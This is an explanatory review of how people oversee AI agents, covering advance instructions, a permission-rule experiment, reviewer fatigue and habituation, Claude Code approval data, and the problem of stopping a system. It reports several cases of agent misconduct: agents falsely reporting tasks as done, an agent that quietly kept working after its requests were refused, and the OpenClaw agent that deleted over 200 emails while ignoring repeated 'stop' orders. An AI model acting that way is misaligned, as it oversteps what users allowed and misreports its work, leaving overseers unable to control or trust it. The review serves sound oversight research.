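Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should leave the instructions better than before. Some rounds happen within a working session and others only when her job changes. The method adapts the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automatic machinery, in which a person plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. With an agent as busy as the secretary, more of this work has to happen before and after the run.

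The loop can break at several points. She may write poor instructions or fail to read the record. The software may fail to convert an instruction into a form the agent can use, or the agent may not follow it. Revisions also have to take effect quickly, or her next inspection will cover behaviour under the old instructions. Baum and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and they concede that present-day agents probably do not meet their requirements. In one study they cite, agents reported completing tasks that they had not completed. Baum and colleagues conclude that if a high-risk agent needs this kind of oversight and cannot yet have it, people should wait to deploy it.

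### Orders written in advance

Armed forces face a similar problem because some machines act too fast or too slowly for a person to supervise continuously. Nobody can think through each step of a defence against a cyberattack or stay attentive while an unmanned submarine crosses an ocean at a few knots. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for the periods when they cannot intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

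Before signing, commanders would rehearse the operation at a speed that suits human thinking. A simulation would slow down the cyberattack so they could consider each decision, and speed up the ocean crossing so they saw only the eventful parts. They would also have to decide what the machine should not do. Devitt asks what an unmanned vessel should do if it comes across a stranded boat carrying citizens of its own country. It could help, but that might reveal its position.

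The commander's signature counts for little by itself. In medicine, a directive carries more weight after long discussions with experts than after a single conversation. Similarly, commanders who have received only part of the relevant information have not really agreed to what the machine will do. Devitt also wants commanders to be free from pressure or manipulation, including by software that advises them, and able to reason about probabilities and hypothetical cases.

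Devitt acknowledges that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, such as people with dementia, but there is much evidence that they mostly fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life, and no conversation can cover every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they can plan for, and that a machine will not later depart from what was agreed.

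The reply about restricting functions is persuasive for an ocean crossing but weaker for combat, where the enemy tries to create situations the planners did not foresee. A machine's inability to reconsider can also be a disadvantage. A doctor or relative who reads a care directive at the bedside may see that it no longer fits, but no one can make that check for a weapon that is out of contact. Devitt's own example, the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, supports this concern. The British had a detailed plan in phases, and following it nearly led to disaster.

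Wood (2025) is more confident and would accept limits set beforehand in place of a decision on each attack. Wood argues that such limits also keep it clear who is responsible for a weapon that nobody supervises. In Baum and colleagues' terms, these limits are mainly boundaries. Devitt adds a requirement for how well the commander must understand them.

Commanders who decide beforehand have time, expert advice and a quiet room. During the event they can see the particular case, if there is time to look. Deciding beforehand also means relying on other people's judgement, because commanders who know the mission may still overestimate the weapon, and designers who know what a sensor can distinguish don't know where somebody will use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous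 weapon. It includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and how well the staff are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that ordering commanders to consider all this would be enough to make them capable of it.

Running a system and then revising its instructions is also less useful for weapons. The head of the research group can learn from a week of bad refusals, but a commander can't accept an unlawful strike as a way to find out what needs revising. Where the first mistake is unacceptable, most of the learning has to take place in rehearsal, so the value of the directive depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real operation.

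### Letting people write their own rules

Few people have tested how well ordinary users direct an agent in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran an online experiment with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The task required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach: they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass.

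One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. A third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

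| | Approved each action | Model screened actions | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach approved when asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |

People who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less overreach than the group with the model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of requests, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent setting the rules.

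This is weak evidence against deciding in advance, because the participants had mostly not decided. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The few rules that settled something in advance did quite well, blocking 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered. The other 199 overreach actions came back to the participants as requests, and they approved two-thirds of them. As a result, 133 of the 148 overreach actions that got through in this group had a person's approval.

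Participants had some reason to choose "ask" in three of the categories. These contained both required and unwanted actions, so "never" would have blocked useful work and "allow" would have let some overreach through. That reason did not apply to private information, where every action was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful, yet 23 of 35 people still chose "ask". They could not know what would happen that day, and Yan accepts that keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable. But when the requests came, many did not decide as they had said they would. Participants had judged sample actions before the day began, and when actions they had said the assistant should never take came up as requests, they approved 24 of 56.

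The reason people who had written rules approved more is less clear. Selection may explain part of the difference in approval rates, because cautious people who chose "never" received no requests in that category. But it cannot explain the overall gap, since the 40% covers every overreach action for everybody in the group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger. The experiment can't confirm this, because the groups differed in several ways at once. The people with rules made some decisions earlier, made them about broad categories, and saw fewer requests. To isolate the effect of writing the rules, researchers would need another group that worked under the same rules but had not written them.

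Recruitment was also uneven. Yan assigned people at random at first, but later recruited only for the group with rules, to increase its size. The gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the people recruited before that change, although only 16 of them had written rules. Some of the overreach may have been welcome. Of the people who approved each action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but could easily seem helpful. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

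The experiment is therefore better evidence about permission settings than about anticipatory oversight. Its rules covered boundaries and conditions for calling a human but not the other two kinds of content, purposes and considerations, and nobody could revise the rules after seeing the results. Yan's suggestion is closer to the loop. The assistant would notice that a user keeps approving messages to the same person and propose a rule for that person alone, while still asking about new recipients. The experiment's result is still a warning for anyone who relies on conditions for calling a human, because a cautious-looking instruction gives little protection if the person approves most of what comes back.

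Even a firm "never" rule depends on software to identify the actions it covers. The experiment avoided this problem by assigning each action a category in advance. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort 120 real software tools into categories from their names and descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's categories would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to block.

### Instructions that nobody revises

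In the experiment, people in all three groups reported a high degree of control, including those who had blocked the least. Baum and colleagues warn that inspections can become a ritual, and they raise this kind of illusion of control as an objection to their whole method. The better the instructions and signed reviews look, the more easily they can make decisions that nobody really controlled look respectable.

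Baum and colleagues reply that their method makes an empty exercise easier to detect. Instructions that give reasons are harder to fake than a checklist. An inspection has to compare the instructions with the whole series of actions, so it is obvious when a reviewer has only confirmed that a log exists. The person in charge must also answer for harm even if the paperwork is complete. Baum and colleagues concede that none of this prevents the illusion. The requirement to give reasons seems the weakest safeguard, since a language model can now write a page of thoughtful-sounding reasons in seconds.

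The tracking test suggests a more direct check. The head of the group could change an instruction in a copy of the system and see whether the agent behaves differently. If it doesn't, the instruction was not controlling its behavior. She could also have a colleague add a few clearly unacceptable refusals to the record before she reads it. If she approves the record without noticing them, the agent may still be following her instructions, but the instructions no longer change in response to her reasons.

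## How human review holds up over months of use

The head of the research group might read her agent's record closely in the first week and skim it in the sixth month, even though her authority, her instructions and the agent have not changed. The study of approval screens could not have detected such a decline, because each volunteer's session lasted only about 20 minutes. Looking for it requires knowing what a good reviewer needs and which of those things diminish over time.

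### Four conditions, on the first day and later

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that people oversee risky systems mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively if and only if the person has:

- causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, which a broken stop button does not give;
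- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and what would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through with it;
- fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due.

A person with causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible, so in this account an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has the right intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

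Causal power seems the most durable, since it depends mostly on equipment and authority, but it can become doubtful during the work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a programmer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. It may have found a harmless alternative, but the programmer no longer knew what refusing a request achieved.

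Reviewers' knowledge of a system can improve with practice, as they learn which mistakes it tends to make. That knowledge can also fall behind when the system acquires new tools or hands work to other agents that the reviewers cannot see.

Self-control is easy for an overseer on the first day, when the work is new. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The overseer has a working stop button and knows when to press it, but is thinking about something else.

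A reviewer who started out looking for faults may end up trying to clear the queue, without anyone having decided on the change. Management can accidentally make this worse. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability may make reviewers more attentive, but that reviewers who must file a report for every override may let a bad output stand.

Each condition can therefore hold on the first day and fail later. Causal power and knowledge are mostly at risk when the system changes, while repetition can weaken self-control and intentions even if the system stays the same.

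### What repetition does to attention

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of the job that he built. People watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps against a plain white background and had to report its rare double jumps. Over a two-hour watch, their accuracy fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

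Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or information about how well people were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline.

Psychologists still disagree about what exactly gets worse. Suppose a reviewer at first catches 80% of bad requests and wrongly refuses 10% of good ones. An hour later, the reviewer catches only 60% of the bad ones. The share of good requests that the reviewer now refuses helps to show why:

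- If it has dropped to 3%, the reviewer can still tell good from bad equally well but wants more evidence before refusing.
- If it is still 10%, the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart.
- If it has dropped to 7.5%, both figures are a quarter lower than before, which is what would happen if the reviewer judged as well as ever but ignored a quarter of the requests.

The usual measure of the ability to tell them apart is

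d′ = z(bad requests refused) − z(good requests refused),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The reviewer starts at 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. An hour later, d′ is practically unchanged in the first case (2.13), but it is 1.53 in the second and 1.69 in the third. A reviewer who has stopped looking some of the time can thus appear to have lost some ability, and Klein and Feltmate warn that the data make the two hard to separate.

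In separate experiments published in 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that they became worse at detecting one. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent work in which reluctance and lapses of attention explain the decline more reliably than a loss of ability. If this also applies to people who approve an agent's requests, tired reviewers can still spot problems but use that skill less.

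The rarity of a problem also affects how often people report it. In another experiment from the 1960s, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the rest, as it was in 2% to 36% of cases. The rarer the larger disk was, the less often people reported it when it was there, and the less often they reported one that wasn't there. Dangerous requests from a software agent are usually rare, so its reviewers work under conditions that make people less likely to object.

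A decline of this kind sets in within an hour and a break can reverse it, so it cannot explain why somebody reviews less carefully in the sixth month than in the first. Over-reliance on automation is a better explanation. People who have seen a system work well for a long time check it less than they should. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes the extreme case, in which a system fails once in 10 million hours and its operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. In an experiment reported in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people noticed more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand.

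Over-reliance can reinforce itself, because a reviewer who skips a check without anything bad happening learns that skipping it is safe. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called this "learned carelessness". Sterz and colleagues are unsure whether to count it as a loss of self-control or of fitting intentions. Over-reliance is not inevitable, however. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect.

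After many similar and mostly harmless requests, people stop taking in their content. This habituation does not require any belief about the system. A programmer in Salerno and colleagues' study had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always much alike: "So after that, I stopped caring."

### 400 reviewers of AI-written code

The most detailed evidence about months of review comes from open-source software, where programmers propose changes and somebody else reviews them before they become part of the program. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviews of changes written by AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin over about seven months of 2025. They selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten such changes, and who had written 11,429 reviews in total. They then compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the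 latest tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

(The remaining reviews only commented, without approving the change or asking for another version.)

Comments per review fell by 22%. The rise in approvals is smaller, from 30.1% to 36.8%, when each reviewer's record is split into an earlier and a later half. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so and 20% did not change.

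Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, given in to a growing backlog, or become habituated. They favour habituation, mainly because of the comments. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more code but inspect it as thoroughly as before. Instead, the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56).

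This argument is weaker than it looks. If the code improved, a reviewer who read every line would also approve more often and comment less, so the correlation could reflect either better code or less careful reading. The median wait between a proposal and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this doesn't settle the matter, because the wait includes time in the queue and nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading.

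Other comparisons rule out some simple explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. The proposed changes did not become smaller over the period, and reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Among people who reviewed code from several agents, approval rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and Codex, which makes it less likely that one improved product caused the whole rise.

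But companies updated all these agents during 2025. To separate the effect of better agents from the effect of experience, Yu and colleagues estimated for each reviewer whether approval followed the number of past reviews or the date. It followed the number of reviews. This is some evidence against the idea that the agents simply improved. However, the two effects are hard to separate for one person, because the number of reviews rises with the date and half the reviewers had written 17 reviews or fewer. Experience could also improve the code itself, because a programmer who both assigns an agent's tasks and reviews the results may learn which tasks it does well and stop assigning it the others.

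Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, and they acknowledge that if the agents improved, approving more of their code would be rational. So the study shows that reviewers came to treat AI-written code differently as they gained experience, but not that they let more faults through. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to trace later defects back to the reviews, or plant faults and see which reviewers catch them.

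Reviewers can be justified in reading less carefully. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which people seek out information according to its expected value and the cost of getting it. Suppose a careful reading costs €2 in reviewer time and one change in 100 contains a fault. If a fault costs €100 to repair, a careful reading saves at most €1 on average and is not worth the time. If a fault costs €10,000, a reading that always finds it saves €100 on average. Reading less carefully could be sensible for a small website but reckless for payment software, so a good track record alone does not justify trust.

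### What a 97% approval rate can mean

The most widely quoted figure on approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Anthropic concludes that many users are probably clicking without reading, but grants that most requests are likely safe and routine.

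The approval rate alone cannot support that conclusion. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches only about one dangerous request on average. Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. This shows that users are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan merely because they prefer another way to do the job.

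Anthropic ran a more informative experiment because it knew which request was dangerous. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

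The drop is consistent with habituation, or with the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found. But more than four-fifths of the testers missed the dangerous command even when it came early, so long repetition cannot explain most of the failures. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people.

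Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures. It published them to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A product that interrupts less is also more attractive, and Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more code changes. This interest doesn't make the 13.6% figure wrong, but the test used clearly dangerous commands, and real ones can be less obvious. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic account of the check, reports that it let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic conceded there that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

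Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions themselves and in 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

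### From approving to watching

Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without any approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this with Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Carelessness may not explain the difference, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

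Anthropic attributes this pattern to a change in method. Newcomers check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and would mean that people move from deciding on particular actions to supervising continuously. But Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because that was the default setting. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

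The reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Many of these interruptions improve the work but have little to do with danger. The data show that experienced users pay some attention, but they don't show whether those users are attentive when the agent is about to delete something important. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, although they may have watched some of those turns and found nothing wrong.

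Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action. Such laws would slow its own product, but the argument does not depend on its motives, because if people catch 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, requiring them to press "approve" adds little safety. Watching also has a weakness, since someone waiting for a rare mistake in a long stream of good work is doing much the same job as Mackworth's radar operators. As Anthropic notes, this job is also easier in software than elsewhere because people can test a program before they release it. A mistake in an email to a customer can't be caught this way once the email is sent.

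### What reviewers report about their work

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. That is probably an underestimate, since people may not notice the change or may not want to admit it. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and social media, so the sample was not random.

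People do not relax equally about everything. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they had not expected. This is a reasonable way to ration attention, but it works only if a dangerous request looks dangerous. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, point out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, although approving it allows whatever is in the script. They analysed 290 public reports in which agents misused or could have misused people's files. User review was one of the causes in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without being asked, and in 31 the request had not made clear what would happen. (Some reports involved both.)

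Time pressure can override good review habits. One programmer said of having three hours to deliver something, "I'm not going to read anything." This person knows how to review code but at that moment wants to finish more than to find faults. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that infers what users want from their past approvals, because it could treat a month of tired clicking as a preference and stop asking for approval.

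Boredom also affects reviewers who have plenty of time. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors at a German university who spent three months reviewing an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable but the reviewing boring and tiring, and they mentioned the reviewing less and less in their weekly meetings.

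The tutors were most bothered by not knowing whether their comments had any effect. They had good reason to wonder, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them change the assistant, and the researchers used them to revise its instructions only once, in the ninth week. So for most of the term, the tutors had little causal power over the assistant. One of them described reporting a mistake as "a dopamine hit", but that feeling could easily wear off if the same mistake came back every week. This suggests that losing causal power can lead people to lose fitting intentions.

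In the ninth week, Faas and colleagues gave the tutors a new interface that let them choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other, receive comments on their feedback and write to students. Most said they felt more competent afterwards, and they liked choosing and sharing conversations. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot make up for a missing link between what reviewers do and what the system does next. The study recorded how eight people experienced the work but not how many mistakes they caught, so it cannot show whether happier tutors were better reviewers.

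### Fewer requests

The obvious remedy is to ask people less often. Anthropic's figures partly support this, since testers who had answered many requests did worse. The disk experiment suggests a further benefit if software removes the right requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which five are dangerous, and a filter automatically approves 950 of the safe ones. The reviewer sees the other 50, and one in ten is dangerous instead of one in 200. Reviewers should then be more willing to object, and they have more time for each request.

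Filtering out harmless actions before human review may help little in practice. In Yan's experiment, people whose assistant did this approved no smaller a share of the overreach they saw than people who answered every request. The simulated day was probably too short to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about months of use. But it does suggest that people don't automatically use the time they save to read more carefully. The reviewer also never sees a dangerous action that the filter wrongly approves.

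Zhong and colleagues reduce the number of requests in a different way. Their system holds an agent's changes to files in a separate area, where the agent can inspect and undo them, and the user reviews the remaining changes at the end. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can make the agent unread a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as with ordinary permission requests, and needed the user less often. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review.

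When users review a list of changes at the end of a task, mistakes stay reversible until they accept the list, regardless of how closely they were paying attention. But the results do not show that people read the final list any better than they read individual requests. A user who accepts every list without looking is still approving changes unread, only at the end of the task instead of during it.

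### Breaks and rotation

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of an agent's code, but did not test this. In the older experiments, Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour's rest, which supports short breaks within a long watch. It doesn't show that a reviewer who has become less careful over six months will recover after a week on other work.

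Some of Yu and colleagues' findings suggest that the kind of rotation matters. People who reviewed code from several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts. If this was habituation, they had become used to reviewing AI-written code in general, so moving a reviewer from Copilot to Devin would probably do little. A team would have to give the reviewer different work altogether. However, the replacement may know less about the program, and a fresh reviewer who doesn't understand the code can miss as much as a bored expert.

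They also suggest rechecking the work of anyone who approves many changes in a row. This could work quite well at the approval rates in their study, since a reviewer who normally approves 42% of changes would rarely approve 20 in a row. It would be much less useful for Claude Code's requests. If 3% of requests should be refused and these arrive at random, there is a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) that the next 50 should all be approved. The audit would therefore flag many reviewers who had made no mistakes.

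### Planted test cases

An organisation could instead plant a few requests that a careful reviewer ought to refuse, as long as it ensures that approving them causes no harm. This directly measures how often reviewers refuse the requests they should, which approval rates don't show. Anthropic's experiment shows that this can be done on a large scale and can reveal failures that nobody would suspect from a 97% approval rate.

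Anthropic did not test whether planted cases also keep people careful, but there are reasons to expect some effect. Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing reduced the decline in their performance, and reviewers can get this feedback on planted cases because the right answers are known. Planted cases also make bad requests less rare. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which practice with a system's errors helped people recognise them later. But none of this evidence comes from people who had reviewed an agent's work for months, and reviewers might learn to spot planted cases while still missing real ones. Organisers would have to vary the planted cases and base them on mistakes the agent has made.

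The feedback would need to be quick and specific. A reviewer who hears within a minute "You have just approved the deletion of the customer database" learns more than one who gets a reminder to be careful. Such reminders made no difference to Mackworth's observers. The tutors' experience suggests that reviewers also need to hear about their successes, such as a real fault they caught that the developers then fixed. An organisation that cannot tell them this may not know whether their reviews have any effect.

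## Keeping the ability to stop a system and take over

A reviewer who spots a bad request can simply refuse it. Stopping a system that is already running takes more, and afterwards somebody may have to do its work. In the harbour, the relief officer has a recall button and every right to press it at 20:00. For the recall to succeed, six things have to go right, and each can go wrong:

1. The officer notices that something is wrong. The status display may show a normal patrol while the boats chase a fishing boat.
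2. The officer understands the problem. A boat that turns sharply may be pursuing a vessel, avoiding a rock or drifting with a broken rudder.
3. There is enough time. The boats may be 30 seconds away from the vessel.
4. The officer gives the command. The button may be in another room, or the officer may wait for a superior to agree.
5. The boats obey. The radio link may be down, or a boat may complete a manoeuvre before turning back.
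6. Somebody carries on the work. If no crewed boat is free, the recall leaves the harbour unguarded.

The officer still has the right to intervene in all of these cases. Suppose each of the first five steps succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded. The officer then stops the boats in time in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵), and a button that never fails would raise this only to 81%. The boats can stop even if the sixth step fails, but an officer who knows that nobody can take over the boats' work may hesitate to press the button.

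The same steps apply to software agents. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that referring a case to a person achieves little if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to handle it. They add that a system that hands back control must allow for slow responses and for actions already under way.

### An agent that did not stop

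In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to her main email inbox. Her field is making AI systems do what people intend. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to".

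The agent began deleting emails anyway. Her screenshot shows that she asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it at 6:01 not to do that, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. It kept running commands to clear the inbox. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. It stopped only when she killed every process on that machine, she wrote in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails.

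Yue blamed "compaction", in which an agent's software shortens the record of a long conversation so that the model can still process it. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her original instruction disappeared from the record. That explains why the agent stopped waiting for approval, but not why the later messages had no effect.

Both "wait for me" and "stop" were text that the agent's model had to read and act on. Killing the processes worked because the operating system can end a program even if the program doesn't respond. Yan takes the case as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. Yue could have enforced "wait for me" by letting the agent read emails but not delete them. To enforce "stop", she would have needed a control on her phone that used a separate program to cut off the agent's access. The agent apologised and promised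 that it would not happen again, but this promise was also text that another compaction could remove.

Yue noticed the problem, understood it and gave the command within minutes, and few users would be better qualified to do that. The agent did not obey, and she lost more time getting to the computer. Forcing a stop by killing everything on a machine also ends unrelated work and can leave a task half finished, such as a payment that has been sent but not recorded in the accounts. Forcing a stop is harder when the agent runs on a distant server or has passed work to other agents.

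### Bainbridge's argument

Stopping an email agent is enough, because its owner can sort the inbox by hand the next day. Other systems need someone to take over at once. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that good automation makes people worse at taking over. Her argument mainly concerns industrial plants where operators watch an automatic process and step in when it fails.

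Designers automate the tasks they can specify, which leaves operators to handle the unusual cases with little practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. The operator may then be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a badly judged adjustment.

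Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who has to take over suddenly lacks that preparation. The automation may also have hidden the fault by compensating for it, so nobody sees a trend until it is beyond control.

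When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job requires more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A lack of skill can also stay hidden for years, because the first people to supervise a new system often learned to do the work by hand and their successors will not have.

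More reliable automation can still reduce the number of failed takeovers, even if operators get less practice. Suppose better software cuts the number of faults that need a person from ten a year to one, while lack of practice raises the chance of a failed takeover from 5% to 30%. The expected number of failed takeovers falls from 0.5 to 0.3 a year, but each remaining fault is six times as likely to lead to one. An organisation that counts only faults will not notice this higher risk per fault.

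### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded in its July 2012 final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots had to fly by hand at high altitude while the captain was on a rest break.

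| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

(An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose.)

The aircraft's control surfaces and engines responded to the pilots' commands throughout. The original fault, wrong speed readings caused by ice, lasted at most a little over a minute on any display. But less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the copilot's inputs had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it could fly safely.

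The pilots noticed at once that they had lost the autopilot and the speed readings, but they did not understand what the aircraft was doing. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The BEA suggests that they may have doubted it or failed to register it among the other alarms, and that the copilot at the controls may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The warning also stopped when the measured speed became too low for the system to treat its readings as valid. When the copilot later lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

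The captain had nearly 11,000 hours of flying experience and returned with less than three minutes left. According to the BEA, the captain would have had to question the copilots about what had happened, but the situation was too urgent. The captain had full authority and working controls, but lacked the understanding of the current state that operators in Bainbridge's plants took up to half an hour to acquire.

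The accident supports Bainbridge's point about practice. Neither copilot had trained in real flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude. In the previous six months, the more experienced of the two had flown 204 hours but made only 11 take-offs and nine landings, the stages at which airline pilots do most of their manual flying. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

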